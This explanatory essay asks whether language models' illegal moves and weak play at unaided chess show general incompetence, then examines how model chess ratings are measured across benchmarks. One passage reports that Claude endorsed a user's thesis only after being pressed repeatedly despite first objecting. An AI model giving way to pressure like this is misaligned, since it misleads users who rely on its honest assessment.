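# What failure at unaided chess shows about a language model's general competence

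## The argument from chess failure, and the terms needed to judge it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Language models can recite the rules of chess and discuss its openings fluently, but since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, people playing against them have repeatedly caught them making illegal moves. Some critics argue that chess is simple, with 64 squares and rules that fit on a few pages, so if a model can't handle it after training on an enormous amount of text about it, nobody should trust that model with a large software project or, by the same reasoning, a factory or an army.

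Judging whether the conclusion follows is harder than judging whether the models play badly, and it requires a few terms from machine learning and chess.

### Language models, engines and ratings

A language model takes in text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. They call it a reasoning model if this further training has taught it to write out long working before it answers. Chess also reaches the model as text. As Massaro explains in *LLMs Can't Teach You Shit*, "Nf3", the notation for moving a knight to the square f3, is a string to predict, no different in kind from the word "eggs".

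A chess engine is a program built only to play chess. Stockfish, which is free and open-source, is among the strongest in the world. An engine stores the position exactly, updates it after every move, lists the available moves and then looks ahead. The number of possible positions grows quickly: White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 positions after one move each. In Massaro's example, with 20 choices at every turn, ten turns give 20^10 sequences, about ten trillion, while a program that keeps only three promising moves per turn has 3^10, or 59,049, to examine. Much of an engine's strength therefore depends on how well it discards bad lines early. Stockfish now uses a neural network to judge positions, alongside ordinary code that generates the legal moves. The critics' complaint is about language models, and they readily grant that other neural networks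 play superb chess.

Whether a move is legal depends on the whole board. Under the laws of FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, a bishop, rook or queen can travel only along clear lines, and no move may leave the player's own king under attack. A pawn that could advance on one turn may be unable to on the next, because an enemy queen has moved onto a line where only that pawn shields the king. The pawn move is written the same way in both cases. A bad move can still be legal, such as one that loses a queen for nothing. People do make illegal moves, often enough for FIDE to need a penalty. In ordinary tournament play, the arbiter restores the position and gives the opponent two extra minutes after a player's first illegal move, and the player loses the game after a second.

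Playing strength comes as an Elo rating, a number from which one can compute the expected score between two players. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If the stronger player leads by *D* points, that player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

With equal ratings this gives 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) has 0.92 for a gap of 392 to 411 points because it is based on a slightly different curve. After each game the rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and the expected score. FIDE sets the constant at 20 for an established adult rated below 2400, so a favourite with a 400-point lead gains 1.6 points by winning and loses 18.4 by losing. Ratings are relative to the other players in the pool, so a rating that a language model earns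 against other language models or weakened engines is on a different scale from a club player's, even when the two numbers match.

### What "unaided" covers

FIDE sets a clear standard for human players. They may not use notes, outside advice or a second board for analysis, but they can see the position throughout the game.

For a language model, unaided chess means that the model picks its own moves with no engine, no code and no list of legal moves. A reasoning model's written working is within the definition, since the model produces it. The definition leaves one condition open, and it matters a great deal: tests differ on whether they show the model the current board. Some give only the moves so far, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", and the model has to work out from them where everything now stands. Others give the position, commonly as a FEN string (short for Forsyth–Edwards Notation).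 After White opens by advancing the king's pawn two squares, the FEN is

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1`

The slashes separate the eight rows of the board, starting from Black's side. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits count empty squares. The "b" means that Black is to move, and "KQkq" that both sides may still castle on either wing. The "e3" is the square the pawn skipped over, which matters for a special kind of capture, and the last two numbers are move counters. Anyone who can read the line knows where every piece is. Board tracking means keeping that knowledge up to date from the moves alone.

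A model that gets only the list of moves is doing something close to blindfold chess. In *Playing chess with GPT*, vttoth argues that much of the mockery comes from misunderstanding this. He says one can't expect a language model to keep track of the board from turn to turn, but one can expect legal and moderately competent moves from an advanced model that receives the current position each time. Others find this excuse too generous. In the comments under an early essay, one reader objected that human players look at the board before each move. Another replied that masters play blindfold with about a minute each for the whole game and still track the position perfectly. The first answered that people do a lot of silent work between blindfold moves, and that it is arbitrary to call this work "internal" but a model's written notes "external". The exchange didn't settle the matter, but it shows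 why one should find out what a model and a human could each see before comparing their results.

Showing a chatbot the board doesn't eliminate every error either. Massaro describes the chatbot tournaments on the YouTube channel GothamChess, whose host gives each chatbot the current position. The chatbots still brought back captured pieces and captured their own. The pieces they brought back usually reappeared on squares they had occupied earlier in the game, which suggests that earlier text interfered with the chatbots' use of the current position.

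### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Chess is small and fully specified. The rules are fixed, and both players can see everything.
2. Language models have read a vast amount about chess: rules, manuals, commentary and the records of a great many games.
3. They still fail at it, playing weakly and making illegal moves.
4. Armies, factories and software projects are larger than chess and much less well specified.
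5. So language models will fail at running those too.

The claims about size are hard to dispute. The claim about reading has to be inferred, because developers seldom publish their training data, but the inference is safe. The claim that the models fail at chess rests on measurements of particular models on particular dates under particular conditions. Most of the dispute is about whether the conclusion follows from these claims.

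Writers use "fail" to support three different conclusions, often within a page of each other: that the model is bad at chess, that it lacks world models in general, and that it will fail at complex work. Each conclusion needs its own evidence.

The first evidence of bad chess was anecdotal. Marcello's essay *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* (2022), which drew the comments about blindfold play, describes asking ChatGPT in December 2022 for an imaginary game between Garry Kasparov and Hikaru Nakamura. The opening looked normal. On move 10 Black put a bishop where a pawn could take it without losing anything in return, and for the next few moves the text continued as if the bishop were safe. On move 14 Black made an illegal move, advancing the pawn that shielded its king from White's bishop. Marcello said ChatGPT lacked "board vision", a chess player's term that he extended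 to mean picturing any situation and how it might change.

In *LLMs aren't world models*, the programmer Yossi Kreinin (2025) describes making a language model fail at chess by playing weak moves, which would rarely have appeared in its training text. A friend who played sound opening moves had found the new model at least as good as himself. Against Kreinin's weak moves, the model gave decent replies with cheerful commentary until about move 10, when it tried to move a knight that was not there. When he repeated the experiment for the essay in August 2025, the model lost track of the board by move 9. These are single games against models he does not name, so they don't establish an error rate, but they suggest why two honest people can form opposite impressions of how well a model plays.

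### From illegal moves to missing world models

Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, has done the most to turn such games into a general thesis. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (late June 2025), he defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of things in some slice of the world. An ant that tracks its position relative to its nest has a world model, as does a video game or a chess engine, which stores the board and updates it after every move. In chess, the world model consists of the tracked board and the rules for changing it.

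Marcus argues that a language model can produce good openings from statistics alone because openings are stereotyped. After e4 and e5, for example, knight to f3 is likely, and so is the usual reply. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, and the model has memorized hardly any of them. A player with a working picture of the board could carry on, but language models start to make illegal moves, and Marcus concludes that they never formed such a picture. His best evidence is that ChatGPT correctly and completely explained why a queen cannot jump over a knight, yet made just such a jump in a game that a reader sent him. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, found the same weakness in o3, then one of OpenAI's newest reasoning models, and forced it into illegal moves after as few as four moves. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Marcus reported in *GPT 5 overdue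 overhyped and underwhelming* that Acher had found it still struggled with the rules.

Marcus extends the argument from chess to language models in general. He writes that working out the rules of chess ought to be "table stakes" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, and that language models never form proper models of anything. He attributes invented book titles, a five-legged puppy in a generated picture and the losses of a small shop run by Claude to the same lack. The chess evidence supports a much narrower claim. An illegal move shows that the model did not use a correct picture of the board on that turn, but not that it had no picture, and it isn't evidence either way about why the shop lost money. Marcus allows one solid exception, a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers reported finding a model of the board.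 Kreinin allows another kind of exception, which is that the numbers language models use to encode words capture gender, though nobody set out to teach it to them. Read closely, both men's position is that world models appear in these systems only patchily and by luck, which is more defensible than the claim that they never do.

A post from July 2026 on a York University site goes further and offers a cause. jonathan (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, starts from a claim of his own: chess is a limited domain, simpler than the real world, with vast training data, so language models should shine at it, and they fall short of a competent human. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the summary at his request. A longer version of that summary, *ChessBench* (2026), takes its name and its figures from a public benchmark on which the best model then had a rating of 1149. (FIDE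 lists nobody below 1400, so that number has no counterpart on its scale.)

*ChessBench* argues that the models' weakness must lie in following the board, not in judging positions, because they chose mediocre moves but made illegal ones at a rate no human player would tolerate. Giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%, and the paper infers that the model could choose tolerably well once it was given the legal options. Since the models had read more chess than any human could in several lifetimes, the paper concludes that the deficit must be "architectural, not a lack of data".

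Each step of the argument is weaker than it looks. A list of legal moves spares the model two tasks, remembering where the pieces are and working out how they may move. The document states at one point that the result cannot distinguish between these, but its closing summary describes the list as "supplying the board state", which a list of moves does not do. If 73% of the answers were legal, more than a quarter were illegal even though the model had been given the permitted moves. Copying a move from a list does not require knowing the board, so some of the failure must have another cause. Ruling out a shortage of data does not show that the architecture is at fault, because the cause could still be the training, including what the developers rewarded and whether anyone tried to make the model good at chess. Claude's agreement adds nothing to the benchmark's numbers, since by jonathan's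 account the model objected at first and agreed only after he had pressed it repeatedly.

### From missing world models to failure at work

Kreinin draws the boldest conclusion about practical work from chess failure. He predicts that language models will never manage large code bases "autonomously". He argues that they would need a model of the program to do so, and that they don't learn to track chess pieces even after reading everything there is to read about chess. In a footnote, he explains that he means "never" in the sense that the formula *y* = *ax* + *b* will never describe a parabola. The limit applies to this kind of system, and another kind of machine learning may well overcome it. He recognizes that a defender could declare any system that succeeds to be no longer a language model, and he trusts people arguing in good faith to settle such cases when they arise.

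He also hedges more than the people who quote him. He calls his claims fuzzy and does not see how to quantify them. He expects that engineering can take language models "very, very far" even though he thinks the approach is fundamentally wrong. Coding agents had failed every time he tried them, and he is puzzled that others get great results from them. He still makes a real prediction about code bases, though, and how models have done on large code bases since August 2025 is more direct evidence about it than chess games are.

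Marcus draws the same kind of inference from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc version almost never. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), Marcus concludes that models like these have only a remote chance of reaching AGI, and that he would not want to entrust "global infrastructure" to a system with such failings. He answers the objection that many people also fail with eight discs by saying that we build computers precisely so that they won't share our limits. But he also expects language models to stay useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade. Evidently he worries about reliability when nobody is checking, and does not think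 that failing a puzzle means failing at all work.

Nobody quoted so far draws conclusions about armies or factories from chess. Marcus does call it "halfway between alarming and preposterous" that the military would use such tools, but he says so after an example about video, in which models described a monkey's trip through a bus and missed that it had stolen a bag. The wider argument applies the same inference from chess to larger activities, and it deserves an answer because readers would naturally draw that conclusion.

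Any of the three conclusions can be true without the others. Kreinin points out that a model may stop failing at chess because its developer has quietly given it an engine or many practice games, which would improve its chess and nothing else. A model could track a board perfectly and still be hopeless at running a warehouse because it lacks judgement about people or any sense of when to stop. It could also play terrible chess and write good software, if software depends on other abilities or if files and tests hold the information that the model would otherwise lose. So if a new model plays clean chess, the argument loses its evidence, but this doesn't show that the model is fit for anything else.

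### What the argument takes for granted

One unstated premise is that reading about a game should produce skill at it. *Fair Go* (2023), a blog post replying to Marcus, disputes this. It argues that the rules explain how the pieces move but not how to play, that people learn strategy by losing, drawing and eventually winning, and that no one is likely to learn it by reading about millions of games. The post promotes a rival approach to language, and it is wrong to say that neural networks can't play chess well, since Stockfish uses one to do so. Its point about human learning is reasonable, but it applies to playing strength and not to legality. A beginner who has just read the rules and has a board on the table can get through a first game with few or no illegal moves. The premise is therefore weak when critics cite low ratings, but much stronger when they cite illegal moves by a model that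 was given the position.

Kreinin raises a different doubt about it, one that counts against his own side. Language models learn to predict the text of chess games, and he thinks knowing where the pieces are would help with that "very marginally, if at all". This is debatable, because if middlegame positions hardly ever repeat, as Marcus says, a predictor that ignores the board should do badly on them, and training should favor tracking the board. But if Kreinin is right, models had little reason to learn board tracking, and their failure to learn it tells us little about skills that developers do work on. He evidently saw this, because he allows that models might fail at chess "for silly reasons you could easily fix", and moves on to subjects where developers had more reason to try, such as how image editors blend layers and how Python behaves when several threads share a list.

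The argument also assumes that chess is easier than the other tasks in every way that matters. Chess is certainly smaller, but a small and fully specified task can be very hard for a given kind of mind. Most people would sooner run a shop for a week than multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads. Unaided chess requires exact recall of a changing state on every turn, with no notes and no partial credit. A commenter on Marcello's essay, no admirer of ChatGPT's chess, granted that the models are "practically architecturally designed to be bad at" this. Real work is vaguer and bigger, but people doing it can take notes. In June 2025, ChatGPT lost to a chess program for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s. In IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess*, a specialist named Hay guessed that ChatGPT would probably win if it could write code and had a notepad to keep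 track of the game. That guess is not a test result, but if it is right, ChatGPT lost under a restriction that few employers would impose.

The argument also requires that chess, soldiering, manufacturing and programming all depend on a single ability, so that a model lacking it in one lacks it in all. Skill at chess does not imply skill at the others, since Stockfish tracks the board without error and cannot do anything else. The critics need failure at chess to imply failure elsewhere, so whatever a model lacks when it moves a knight that is no longer there must also be necessary for running a factory. They suggest that the missing ability is a world model, which is reasonable because running a factory plainly requires some record of what is where. But "world model" may be one label for many separate pieces of learning. People who are good at keeping a chess position in mind may be no better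 than others at keeping track of a budget, and *Fair Go* doubts that chess is much use even as training for military strategy, where the best commanders break the rules. If a model learns its representations piecemeal, as Kreinin believes, a gap in one place is weak evidence of a gap in another.

### The argument at its strongest

A better version of the argument uses chess to detect errors that come from losing track of the current state. It needs neither the premise about reading nor the one about difficulty. In most work, these errors are hard to notice. A report may contradict its own third page, or a calculation may use the old value of a quantity that changed two steps earlier, while the prose still reads smoothly. In chess, the same error produces a move that a few lines of code can reject. *ChessBench* describes the failure in chess as "unambiguous and checkable", where elsewhere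 it would be "a silently wrong number buried in a calculation".

In 2022 Marcello asked ChatGPT for a story about a goose who tries and fails to prevent the end of the world. In the next-to-last paragraph, darkness consumes the goose and the world ends. The last paragraph says that those who heard his story will always remember his bravery, although nobody is left to have heard it. Marcello was looking for this kind of slip and still needed a second look to see it. He compares it to the chess game, where the text carried on as if pieces were safe or free to move when they were not. Kreinin's exchange about Python is a more serious example of the same thing. The model confidently wrote that a planned change to the language would let careless programs corrupt memory, and cited crash reports as proof. Kreinin had to point out that these were bug reports, which is a sign that the language's designers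 regard such crashes as defects to fix. A reader who knew less would have accepted the false claim.

In this version of the argument, the model has a fault that is easy to see in chess and hard to see elsewhere, so a clean-looking report or program is poor reassurance. In the weaker version, a model which fails at something easy must fail at something hard. Both assume that the lapse on the board and the lapse in the report have a common cause. These essays offer little support for that assumption beyond the resemblance between a goose story and a chess game. *ChessBench* asserts that the same failure shows up in multi-step physics and chemistry, but gives no data. To make the case, someone would have to show that models which lose track of the board more often also lose track of other work more often, when a careful person checks that work line by line.

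## How to measure how well a model plays chess

Comparing a model's lapses at chess with its lapses in other work requires measuring its chess soundly. The most famous result, ChatGPT's loss to the Atari 2600 in June 2025, was a single casual game and doesn't provide a sound measurement. Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, ran the Atari's chess program at its beginner level and relayed the game to ChatGPT. The model was probably GPT-4o, the default at the time, which is not a reasoning model. ChatGPT confused rooks with bishops and blamed the Atari's crude piece icons, so Caruso switched to standard notation, but it kept losing track of the pieces. For about 90 minutes he corrected its mistakes about the position and talked it out of bad moves, until it conceded.

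The game is good evidence that this model could lose track of a board, but one game isn't enough to estimate an error rate or a rating. The input changed partway through, so mistakes in reading pictures are hard to separate from mistakes in chess. Caruso's corrections also make it unclear how much of the play was ChatGPT's own.

A proper test specifies in advance what the model sees, whether it plays whole games, who its opponents are, how illegal moves are penalized, how long it may reason, and which rating scale is used. Some of these choices can change a model's rating by more than a thousand points.

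### What the model sees

The best-documented tests show the model the current position, so they don't measure blindfold play, and vttoth's excuse about board tracking doesn't apply to errors made in them. But the tests present the position in different ways, which affects the scores.

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest of these tests. On each turn the model can fetch the board, fetch a list of the legal moves, or make a move, but it gets no record of the earlier moves. Because the model can look up the legal moves, this is not strictly unaided chess. The board is shown as a diagram made of chess symbols. The researchers also tried supplying a FEN string instead, counting a draw as half a win when they scored the games. With this change, the score of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model run on its low-effort setting, rose from 73.3% to 95.0% against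 the same opponent. The score of Grok 3 Mini, a small model from xAI, rose only from 61.7% to 63.3%.

With 30 games per setting, a score near 75% has a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points either way. The change in Grok's score is therefore not meaningful, but chance is unlikely to explain the change in o4-mini's. Both formats gave nearly the same information about the position, so some of what looked like bad chess was difficulty reading the diagram.

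Adding the earlier moves cut o4-mini's blunders from 11.2% of its moves to 1.6%, but raised its score only from 73.3% to 76.7%. A blunder here is a move that lowers a player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. A player can blunder often and still beat a very weak opponent, so most of the improvement did not show in o4-mini's score.

### Single positions or whole games

The kind of test that takes the least computation gives the model one position and one question about it. *ChessQA* (2025), by Wen, Tang and Anderson, uses a range of such questions, from which pieces can give check to which side has the better position. In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), the task is always to find the best move. The research group generated the 100 positions itself, so they can't have been in any model's training text. To do this, it started games with six random moves by each side and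 had Stockfish play on at a randomly chosen strength. It then searched for positions with a single best move that the weakened Stockfish had missed, and threw out those where the answer was an obvious capture. The model receives each position as a FEN string and scores only if its move matches the answer exactly.

These positions are hard for people too. Five players tried 20 each, and those who reported a time spent about two to seven minutes per puzzle. The best two, with US federation ratings of 2400 and 2035, each solved 75%. A player with a rating of 2265 solved 50%, one with 1700 solved 47%, and one with an online rating of 2000 solved 40%. The order doesn't follow the ratings, which is unsurprising with so few puzzles. The puzzles they tried were also somewhat harder than the whole set, as AI models average 5.4 percentage points lower on them.

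No leading model reached 40% when Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, but the group has since withdrawn those scores. In October 2026 an outside auditor, Generality Labs, pointed out that several Claude configurations often used up their token budget without submitting a move. Unanswered puzzles counted as wrong, so scores were low partly because models didn't finish. Version 2, which Epoch AI released on 14 October, prompts a model to continue if it stops early and tells it to move immediately once it has used a million tokens. Epoch AI says the new scores are broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable.

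Epoch AI thinks chess has little broader significance, but it values chess puzzles as a test because they are cheap and plausibly exercise planning and spatial reasoning.

A puzzle score is a poor guide to how well a model will play a whole game. In spring 2024, *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* gave models the same 1,000 puzzles and converted the results to ratings. GPT-4o solved 50.1%, answered with an illegal move 12.7% of the time, and received an "adjusted Elo" of 1790, which sounds like a decent club player. Yet a later version of GPT-4o is rated −53 after 211 games on the public list *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which has no minimum rating. The scales differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than 1,800 points. Someone solving a puzzle knows there is something to find, and an illegal answer loses only that puzzle. In a game, the player has to notice the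 opportunities, and one lapse can ruin all the good play before it.

Even a good measure of single moves can hide large differences in strength. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested several models on 1,000 positions from human games and counted how often they avoided a mistake, defined as a loss of 10% or more in expected win rate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided mistakes in 89.0% of positions, and the paper's own system, which joins a small language model to a chess engine's neural network, did so in 97.1%. The difference is only eight percentage points, but in whole games the two were about 500 rating points apart, enough for the stronger to score roughly 95% of the available points.

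### Whom the model plays

Kolasani and colleagues first tested each model against a program that picks legal moves at random, to see whether the model could get through a game before asking how well it played. Each model played 30 games as Black, with a limit of 100 moves a side.

Among the models that scored above zero, reasoning models won an average of 45.4% of their games and the others won 0.7%. Another 35 models, nearly all without reasoning training, scored zero because they broke the test's rules of procedure in every game. GPT-4o usually survived to the move limit but could hardly ever checkmate an opponent that wasn't trying to stop it. It drew 90% of its games and won 3.3%, so its overall score was close to 50%, which would suggest an even contest to anyone who didn't know how the games ended. On its medium setting, o3 won all 30 of its games, so this opponent was too weak to measure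 o3's full strength.

The researchers then tested the most promising models against Dragon, a commercial chess engine with adjustable strength. A model's results against an engine of known rating give some indication of how it compares with human players.

Google's Kaggle Game Arena has the models play one another instead. It opened in August 2025 with a knockout exhibition for eight models. According to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*, o3 won every match 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok. The proper ranking came from a separate round-robin. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said each pair of models would play more than a hundred games, but the organizers, quoted in Chessdom, described "40+ matches per pairing". They also specified text input, no tools and no checking of moves. A chess columnist for The Spectator called the play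 "woeful" but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the two highest chess ratings in Game Arena by February 2026. A league like this ranks its models reliably if they play enough games. It can't show how well the winner would do against a person, because none of the models has a rating from outside the league.

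The opponent also affects how familiar the positions are to the model. An opponent who plays random moves, or weak ones as Kreinin did, soon produces positions unlike those in the model's training text. Bhaskar and colleagues instead started every game from one of two standard openings, so the early positions were well known. Both choices are defensible, but a model that depends on memorized openings will look better when games start from standard ones.

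### What an illegal move costs

The *Lichess Classical* list follows FIDE's rule for human players. After a first illegal move, the model is told that the move was illegal and may choose again. A second illegal move forfeits the game. Kolasani and colleagues ended a game after three invalid replies on the same turn, or if the model went through ten exchanges without moving.

The program could not read about 62% of the invalid replies as any of the three actions, often because the model wrote a paragraph where a short command was required. The other 38% were illegal moves. Some models lost most of their points through invalid replies. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 32.3% against the random mover by itself. The researchers then had a GPT-4.1 model write the final reply after reading suggestions from R1 and from two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a model that couldn't win by itself. The score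 rose to 62.9%, and no game ended early. R1 had evidently been finding better moves than its score suggested but not giving them in the required form.

This distinction matters for the critics' argument because garbled commands, though a nuisance in practical work, are not evidence that a model has lost track of the board.

ChessBench.ai, the site from which *ChessBench* took its figures, reports legality separately from strength. (It is unrelated to the chess dataset that Google DeepMind released in 2024 under the name ChessBench.) *ChessBench* gives the site's formula for what it calls coherence:

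coherence = (share of moves that are legal) × (share of games with no illegal move).

In July 2026 GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, at 0.915, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.810, Claude Fable 5 at 0.764 and o3 at 0.716. Neither factor in coherence can exceed 1, so Gemini's 0.810 means that at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move.

It takes very few errors to produce a result that sounds this alarming. Suppose a model makes one illegal move in every 200, at random, and each game requires 40 moves from it. It will get through about 82% of its games (0.995^40) without an illegal move, and its coherence will be 0.995 × 0.82, or about 0.81. The *Lichess Classical* list reports that 99.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's moves on its medium setting were legal at the first attempt, which is consistent with this example. The same play can be described as "99.5% of moves legal" or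 "up to a fifth of games spoiled", which give very different impressions. *ChessBench* compares these scores with a human figure of about 1.0, which it asserts without measuring any humans.

### How much reasoning the model may do

Most reasoning models have a setting for how much reasoning they write before answering, usually with levels like low, medium and high. People who quote a model's chess rating often leave out this setting, although it can matter more than which company made the model.

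On the *Lichess Classical* list, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 on medium effort and 1963 on high. These ratings come from 34 and 51 games, so chance can't explain the gap. Legal first attempts also rose from 95.2% to 99.7%, and the cost per game rose from $0.26 to $2.19. Gemini 3 Flash went from 649 on low effort to 1866 on medium. Someone who tried either model only on the lower setting could therefore conclude that it plays like a beginner, even though it plays far better on the higher one.

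Raising a model's effort setting doesn't always improve its rating. GPT-5.5 had its best rating, 523, on low effort. Its ratings on three higher settings were between 378 and 501, but the differences are within the margins of error. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, improved from 1225 on low effort to 1507 on medium and then levelled off.

Long reasoning can also exceed a test's time limit. Kolasani and colleagues allowed ten minutes per reply, and OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes took longer on the higher settings. In games against Dragon, each overrun counted as a loss. The researchers argue that a player who never moves should lose. That rule is reasonable for anyone buying a product, but the resulting score doesn't separate weak chess from slow or faulty service.

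### From results to a rating

Human players' ratings change a little after each game. A model under test doesn't learn from game to game, so there is a simpler method: take all its results together and find the one rating that makes them most probable. Kolasani and colleagues treat each opponent's rating *R*ᵢ as fixed and record the model's result *S*ᵢ as 1, 0.5 or 0. The estimate is the rating *R* at which the expected scores *E*ᵢ(*R*), from the usual Elo formula, add up to the actual total:

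Σ (*S*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ(*R*)) = 0.

For instance, o4-mini on medium effort played 40 games against Dragon at level 1, which has a rating of about 250, and took 21.5 points, or 53.75%. Setting *E* to 0.5375 gives

*R* = 250 + 400 × log₁₀(0.5375 / 0.4625) ≈ 276.

The researchers then add 35 points because the models always had Black, and White has a small advantage. That makes 311.

The uncertainty in the rating depends on how much information the games provide. Each game contributes *E*(1 − *E*)(ln 10 / 400)², which is largest when the players are evenly matched. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Even with forty games against a well-chosen opponent, the standard error here is 55 points, which gives a 95% range of 311 ± 108. This method can't rate a model that wins or loses every game, because any sufficiently high or low rating would fit the results.

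The same calculation gives o3 on low effort a rating of 723, or 758 with the correction, the highest in the study. The next table compares its actual results with those that a rating of 723 predicts.

| Dragon level | Dragon's rating | Games | o3's score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 33 | 81.8% | 94% |
| 2 | 375 | 33 | 72.7% | 88% |
| 3 | 500 | 33 | 75.8% | 78% |
| 4 | 625 | 33 | 68.2% | 64% |
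| 5 | 750 | 32 | 71.9% | 46% |
| 10 | 1375 | 33 | 3.0% | 2% |

The predicted and actual totals agree, as they must, at about 122.5 points, but the fit at individual levels is poor. As Dragon's rating rose by 500 points, o3's score fell only from 82% to 72%, then dropped sharply at level 10. One likely cause is overruns, which would lower o3's score against weak and strong opponents alike. Another is that Dragon's levels may not be evenly spaced, because the figure of 125 rating points per level is an estimate. Either way, o3's rating of 758 is an average over behaviour that a single rating doesn't describe well.

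The scale comes from chess.com, a playing site where the average rating is about 611. On that scale, o3 was slightly better than the average user in 2025. In September of that year, Saplin wrote in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could also beat an average chess.com player. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, which continues the study, also ties its ratings to chess.com through Dragon. Other scales can give very different ratings for the same play, and the random mover's ratings on two scales are 522 points apart. Kolasani and colleagues put it at −122 after 4,000 games against Dragon, while the *Lichess Classical* list fixes it at 400 because Lichess, another playing site, gives nobody a lower rating.

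### One model, five ratings

Chess leaderboards disagree considerably about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026. Doroshenko (2026) reported in April in *AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter that collects benchmark results, that the model led both the LLM Chess leaderboard and the AI Chess Leaderboard.

| Source | Date (2026) | Opponents or scale | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
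| *ChessBench*, from ChessBench.ai | July | Not stated | 1149 |
| Doroshenko, from LLM Chess | April | Random mover and Dragon, chess.com scale | 1511 |
| Doroshenko, from AI Chess Leaderboard | April | "Reasoning" list | 1869 |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | November | Engines and other models, Lichess scale | 2037 (medium), 2178 (high) |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | October | Eight engines, Lichess scale | 2201 |

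If the lowest and highest ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 1149 would score about one point in 400 games against a player rated 2201.

The top figure comes from a careful but small experiment by a group at Princeton. Each model played four games, two with each colour, against each of eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865. The group limited each model to 32 games because a game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15. The models received the current position as a FEN string along with earlier positions, with reasoning set to high. The prompt asked for a detailed analysis, a best move, the likely continuation and two or three alternatives. Against these opponents, Gemini's rating of 2201 corresponds to about 10 points out of 32, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071 to about 7.5. By the formula above, each rating has a margin of roughly 175 rating points either way, so the experiment doesn't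 establish that Gemini is stronger.

*ChessBench* doesn't describe the opponents, input, number of games or reasoning effort for the bottom figure. On ChessBench.ai, Gemini 3.1 Pro is only 30 points ahead of GPT-5.5, but on the *Lichess Classical* list the gap is more than 1,500 points, whichever effort settings one compares. A different zero point can't fully explain this discrepancy, because it would move every model by the same amount.

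Penalties for illegal moves could compress the scale in this way. If Gemini 3.1 Pro forfeited 19% of its games, the most consistent with its coherence score, it could never score above 81%. If its opponents were all equally strong, that score would put it only about 250 points above them, even if they were weak. Low reasoning effort is the other obvious possibility, since changing a single setting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rating by 1,340 points. Neither explanation is confirmed, and until somebody publishes the test conditions, the 1149 rating is weak evidence of how well Gemini 3.1 Pro can play.

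Tests on similar scales can still give a model very different ratings. The *Lichess Classical* list and the Princeton experiment give Gemini 3.1 Pro on high effort nearly the same rating, but their ratings for GPT-5.6 Sol on high effort differ by 484 points (1587 on the list and 2071 at Princeton), and the margins of error don't overlap. The Princeton prompt asked for analysis and alternatives, which may have led Sol to think much longer about each move. This would fit the difference in cost, since Sol's games on the list have a recorded cost of about $1.20 each, which is a lower bound but far less than the $15 at Princeton.

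### The strongest models in November 2026

The *Lichess Classical* list is the most useful single source for current models, since it gives each model's effort setting, number of games and share of moves that were legal. Models receive the position as a FEN string and a text diagram, along with the moves so far and their own earlier working, but no list of legal moves. The ratings come from Glicko-2, a relative of Elo that also tracks uncertainty, and a few engines with fixed ratings link the list's ratings to those on Lichess. These are some of its entries as of 15 November 2026.

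| Model and effort | Rating | 95% range | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
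| GPT-5.2 (high) | 1072 | 882 to 1261 | 62 | 99.7% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had no entry. The order of the top four could easily change with more games. Claude Fable 5.2 also appears at medium effort with a rating of 1198, but that rating is based on one loss and has a range of 515 to 1881.

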